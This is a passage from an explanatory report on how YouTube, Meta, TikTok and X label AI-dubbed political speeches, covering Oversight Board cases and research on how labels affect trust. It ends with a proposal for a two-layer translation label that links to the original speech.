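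A dub that changes a minister's "we may hold talks" to "we will hold talks" should count as attributing a stance the minister never took, but a TikTok moderator would need the original English recording to notice the change. TikTok can keep unconfirmed content on important public matters out of its main recommendation feed while it checks. This is a sensible middle course, though it would also hold back accurate translations by journalists.

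**X** has no general requirement to disclose AI. X's *Authenticity* (2025) prohibits sharing deceptively altered media as authentic if the changes fundamentally alter its meaning and it could cause serious harm or widespread confusion on public issues. Its examples include "overdubbed audio" and modified subtitles. Misquoting someone in a video can also break the rules. As written, this is the only one of the four policies that clearly covers a bad translation. But X allows people to share manipulated media in non-deceptive ways, and it may not act when it can't reliably tell whether a clip is misleading, which seems likely when its reviewers can't understand the translation.

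| Clip in the minister's cloned voice | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her office's accurate dub | No label required | "AI info" | Label or clear caption | No label required |
| An outsider's accurate dub | Unclear | "AI info" | Label or clear caption | No label required |
| An invented speech | AI label | "AI info", or a stronger label after staff review | Banned even with a label | Banned if deceptive and likely to do serious harm or cause widespread confusion |

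### What happens to unlabelled clips

TikTok may remove, restrict or label undisclosed AI content, depending on the harm it could cause. YouTube may remove videos or suspend creators from its revenue-sharing programme, but only when creators consistently fail to disclose AI content. Meta mentions possible penalties without describing them. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), Meta told the Board that it applies them only after repeated failures to disclose have reached its policy staff, and that they may reduce distribution or temporarily suspend some account features.

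Since March 2026, creators who earn money through X lose their revenue share for 90 days if they post AI videos of armed conflict without a disclosure, and permanently for a repeat offence, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026). 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* (2026) reports that the videos can stay up. A fabricated ceasefire announcement showing only a minister at a podium might not count as a video of armed conflict.

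### Tools for politicians who find their own likeness

YouTube has gone furthest in helping people find AI copies of themselves. In October 2025 it opened its likeness detection tool to creators in its partner programme. Creators submit identification and a short video of their face, and the tool then shows them videos in which AI may have used that face. They can request removal of those videos. In March 2026 YouTube began piloting the tool with government officials, political candidates and journalists. Separately, anyone can ask YouTube to remove AI content that simulates their face or voice. YouTube considers several factors when reviewing these requests, including whether the video is labelled, is satire or has public-interest value.

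At launch, the tool detected faces but not voices, so it would probably miss a dub that leaves the minister's lips unaltered. A search that matched only her face would return every news report about her. Altered lips might trigger a match, but this could happen with her own office's dub as well as with a fabrication.

Meta uses facial recognition to catch scam adverts that misuse celebrities and other public figures. TikTok's *Misleading and false content* advertising rules forbid misusing a public figure's voice or appearance without permission, especially in misleading contexts, and TikTok rejects or restricts adverts with undisclosed AI content. These measures mostly protect people from false endorsements. For translated speeches, a search by voice and content would be more useful, because it could find every dub of the same speech and show which one differs.

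### What the Oversight Board has decided

The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, has never ruled on a translated political speech, but several of its cases involve the same problem of real footage with altered meaning. In February 2024 it considered a video of Joe Biden that someone had edited to make an innocent gesture towards his granddaughter look indecent. Meta had left the clip up because its rule at the time covered only AI videos showing people saying things they hadn't said. The Board agreed that the clip didn't break that rule, but called the rule incoherent and recommended labels instead of removal.

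Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI" that year. It changed the label to "AI info" after photographers complained that it appeared on pictures they had only cropped or retouched, according to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026). The new wording no longer implies that photographers faked their pictures, but it gives viewers less information.

In June 2025, the Oversight Board decided two cases about voices. In the first, a video used a cloned voice to make the former footballer Ronaldo Nazário seem to promote an online game, and the Board said Meta should have removed it as a scam. In the second, politicians seemed to plan vote-rigging in an audio clip posted shortly before elections in Iraqi Kurdistan. The Board wanted Meta to label the clip and every copy of it. It also objected that the label did not exist in Sorani Kurdish, although Facebook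 was available in that language. This criticism matters especially for translated speech, because people who listen to dubs often don't speak the platform's main languages.

The case closest to a dub came in November 2025. Someone had replaced the sound in footage of a protest in Serbia with chants supporting Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president, so that it seemed to show a rally for him in the Netherlands. The false claim lay mostly in the new soundtrack and captions. The Board let the video stay up but decided it needed a "High Risk" label, which Meta reserves for altered content that is particularly likely to deceive people on important public matters.

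In its 2026 decision on the Israel–Iran war, the Board described how Meta's three labels work. Meta adds "AI info" automatically only to still images, because its systems can't yet detect AI video or audio. A dub therefore gets this label only if the uploader discloses the use of AI or Meta's policy staff decide to add it. Only those staff can apply "High Risk" and "High Risk AI". None of the three labels automatically reduces a post's reach, but people may see a warning before they reshare a labelled post.

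That system failed repeatedly in this case. A Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI video of destruction in Haifa, which got more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it nine times, yet neither Meta's reviewers nor its fact-checkers assessed it. After the Board took the case, Meta decided that too much time had passed for a label to matter. The Board disagreed and ordered Meta to apply the "High Risk AI" label.

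Fact-checkers had already debunked a very similar video, but Meta extends their verdicts only to identical or nearly identical posts, and an added line of text may have been enough to avoid a match. A fabrication with the same picture but a different soundtrack could also avoid a match. If Meta relaxed the matching, it might apply a verdict on a fabricated Arabic speech to a faithful Arabic dub that uses the same footage.

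The Board also recommended moving the AI rules out of Meta's misinformation policy, arguing that much AI content and many labels have nothing to do with deception. Honest dubs are one example of such content.

### How often labels appear

Platforms have failed to correctly label most of the AI content that auditors posted as a test. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, uploaded 516 AI-generated posts to several large platforms, and only about 30% received a correct label. The same month The Washington Post uploaded an AI video carrying Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, and it put that notice in the description.

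The main reason is that platforms rely on metadata, which is uneven. Indicator's *X and Trump admin decide fact checking is good actually* noted this when X announced that it would use such data too. The Oversight Board was concerned by reports that even Meta's own AI tools attached credentials and labels to only some of their output. Both audits are more than a year old and predate the EU's marking rules, so the rate may have improved. Neither audit measured dubbed speech.

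Labels also become less informative as AI content becomes more common. Tubefilter (2026) cites research by the video company Kapwing, which found that more than half of the posts TikTok recommended to new accounts were low-effort AI videos. In a feed like that, an AI label hardly distinguishes a minister's dubbed speech from a low-effort AI video.

### Naming the process or warning of deception

A label can describe how someone made a clip or warn that it may mislead. Epstein, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?*, asked more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China which posts each of several terms described. People most consistently applied "AI generated" and "Generated with an AI tool" to content made with AI, whether or not it was misleading, and "deepfake" and "manipulated" to misleading content.

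On that evidence, the "Manipulated media" warning that X introduced in January 2026 would lead most viewers to think an honest dub was deceptive. "AI info" would avoid this but wouldn't warn them about a fabricated clip. No term in the study would suit both kinds of clip.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, tested labels on misleading AI images in preregistered experiments with 7,579 Americans. Every label made people less likely to believe the images' claims, but labels that only mentioned AI did little to make people less willing to engage with the posts. Because all the images were misleading, the experiments can't show how the same labels would affect an accurate translation.

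### Lower trust in what is true

Labels did worse in experiments that included true content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 4,976 people in Britain and the United States. People rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

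In their second experiment, they looked for the reason and found that people assumed AI had written the labelled headlines entirely, without human supervision. That assumption is often wrong for a dub, because a minister wrote the speech and a translator may have corrected every line. A notice such as "AI voice, translation checked by the ministry" should therefore reduce trust in an honest dub less than "AI-generated" would, though this is an inference from text headlines.

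The problem with labelling true content matters because a label is useful only if it helps people tell good dubs from bad ones. One measure is:

discernment = belief in faithful dubs − belief in altered dubs

In a hypothetical example, 70% of viewers believe a faithful dub of a minister's speech and 60% believe a dub containing a promise the minister didn't make. If an AI label lowers both figures by 5 points, discernment, the gap between them, is still 10 points. Viewers are more suspicious but no better at judging what the minister said.

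### Higher trust in what has no label

When some false content has a label, people may take a missing label as a sign that other content is true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) called this the "implied truth effect". In one of their experiments, people said they would share 29.8% of false headlines when no headline had a warning. When some false headlines had warnings, people said they would share 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the false headlines without warnings.

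Those figures allow a rough estimate of how many false items need a warning before warnings reduce sharing overall. If p is the share of false items with a warning, then:

average sharing = 16.1 × p + 36.2 × (1 − p)

This drops below 29.8% only when p is above about 0.32. Indicator found correct labels on about 30% of its test posts, which would be close to the point where labels make no difference. The comparison is loose because fact-checkers' warnings are stronger than AI labels, and the rise for unmarked headlines probably depends on how many others are marked. But it shows why sparse labelling can be useless even if every label works.

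*Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), by Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, found two side effects of AI labels. More than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU judged accurate and inaccurate claims, each shown with a human-made or AI-generated picture. Labels on AI pictures made inaccurate claims less credible, as intended, but they also made accurate claims less credible. Where labels were in use, inaccurate claims with unlabelled human-made pictures became more credible.

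This means that labelling dubs of political speeches could help people who distort speeches without AI. A genuine recording cut off before the speaker says "if the ceasefire holds until 15 March" needs no AI label, and neither do false subtitles written by a person. Either might seem more trustworthy than an accurate dub labelled "AI".

In the third arm of their experiment, Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as true. The implied truth effect disappeared, and people were willing to share only about 27% of the unmarked false headlines. This supports marking checked translations as checked, as well as marking synthetic ones as synthetic.

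### What voters do with a warning

A warning may not stop a fake video from influencing people. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Across three experiments with roughly 175 to 275 people each, some viewers who were specifically warned that the video was fake, and believed the warning, still relied on the confession when judging guilt.

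*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for written political messages. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies and told some of them that an AI had written the text. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the messages shifted opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points, with no significant difference between labels. A label should therefore not weaken a minister's argument in an honest dub, but it also offers little protection against a fabricated one.

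General warnings can also do harm. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to dismiss real political videos and didn't help them spot manipulated ones. A notice on every dubbed speech that "AI can be used to deceive" would probably have the same effect, and would help any politician who wanted to disown a speech.

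Labels may also harm the reputation of people who use them honestly. In a 2024 experiment by New York University's Center on Technology Policy, AI disclaimers on political adverts for fictional candidates lowered people's opinion of the candidate who had made the advert. An office that labels its dub may suffer a similar effect, while an office that relies on YouTube's exemption for its own cloned voice avoids it.

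*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh and colleagues, 2024) reports five preregistered experiments in which 2,215 people tried to tell real speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump from fabricated ones. They did better with sound and video than with a transcript alone, so they relied more on how the politician spoke than on what he said. Fabrications with synthetic voices were harder to identify than the same fabrications with a voice actor.

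Dubbing removes most of the cues that those people used. An English speaker who knows how Biden talks may notice when a clone sounds wrong, but an Arabic speaker has never heard the minister speak Arabic and can't make that comparison. Oddities that would expose a fake in undubbed speech are also normal in a genuine dub. None of these experiments used translated speech, so how much worse people would do with it is unknown.

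### Would a fuller label work?

A fuller label would state the original language, the translator, whether the speaker approved the dub, and where to find the original. For the minister's speech, it might read: "Translated from English. AI copy of the speaker's voice. Translation checked by the ministry's language service. Approved by the ministry. Hear the original from 4:12." A platform could confirm some of these details more easily than others.

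| Part of the label | Who can confirm it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | The platform, if it made the dub | Implies that an original exists |
| AI copy of the voice | The tool that made it | Can lower trust in an accurate dub |
| Translator or reviewer | The person or office named | Anyone can type a name |
| Speaker's approval | The speaker's verified account | Its absence may discredit independent translations |
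| Link to the original | Anyone who opens it | Few viewers will |

The link to the original speech should be the most prominent part of the label. It lets a sceptical viewer, a journalist or a rival politician check the clip instead of trusting the uploader, and it is the only part that an uploader can't honestly provide for an invented speech. A platform should not show "Translated from English" without it. The link should open at the right moment in the speech, because a link to a 50-minute video would meet the requirement but help almost nobody.

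Naming the reviewer should counter the assumption, identified by Altay and Gilardi, that a machine worked alone. A label saying that the speaker approved the translation is useful when the speaker's own verified account confirms it, as Modi's account did when it promoted Fridman's dubs. But if viewers came to expect that label, its absence would count against a journalist's accurate but unauthorised translation. It would be fairer to show approval only as an extra detail that viewers can open, and never to show "not approved" as a warning.

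Viewers could also misread a detailed label. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed social media posts with provenance details to 595 people in the United States and Britain. The details often helped people doubt deceptive media. But when the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, some people stopped believing honest posts. They confused whether the record was reliable with whether the content was true. Viewers might therefore trust a dub with four of the five parts filled in less than one with no label.

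Few people will read a five-line label on a phone, so the label needs two layers. The visible layer could be "Translated from English · AI voice · Hear original", in the language of the dub, with "Hear original" as a button. The second layer can contain the names and approval. "Translated from English" and "AI voice" should also appear in the picture itself, like the EU code's "AI" icon.

YouTube and Meta could do this for their own dubs now, because they already have the original audio, both languages and the timing of each sentence. For uploaded dubs, they would need to start asking in the upload form whether the video is a translation and where the original is. TikTok could also enforce its ban on invented political statements with less work this way, since moderators would start with the recording they need.

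A test of the fuller, two-layer label should include both faithful dubs and dubs with one altered commitment. If every dub were altered, any label that made people suspicious would seem to work. Arabic speakers could watch the minister's dub with no label, with "AI info" or with the two-layer label, and then say whether she promised talks. The researchers would compare how well each group told faithful dubs from altered ones and record how many people pressed the button. If hardly anyone did, the link would still help checkers, but it would not protect ordinary viewers.
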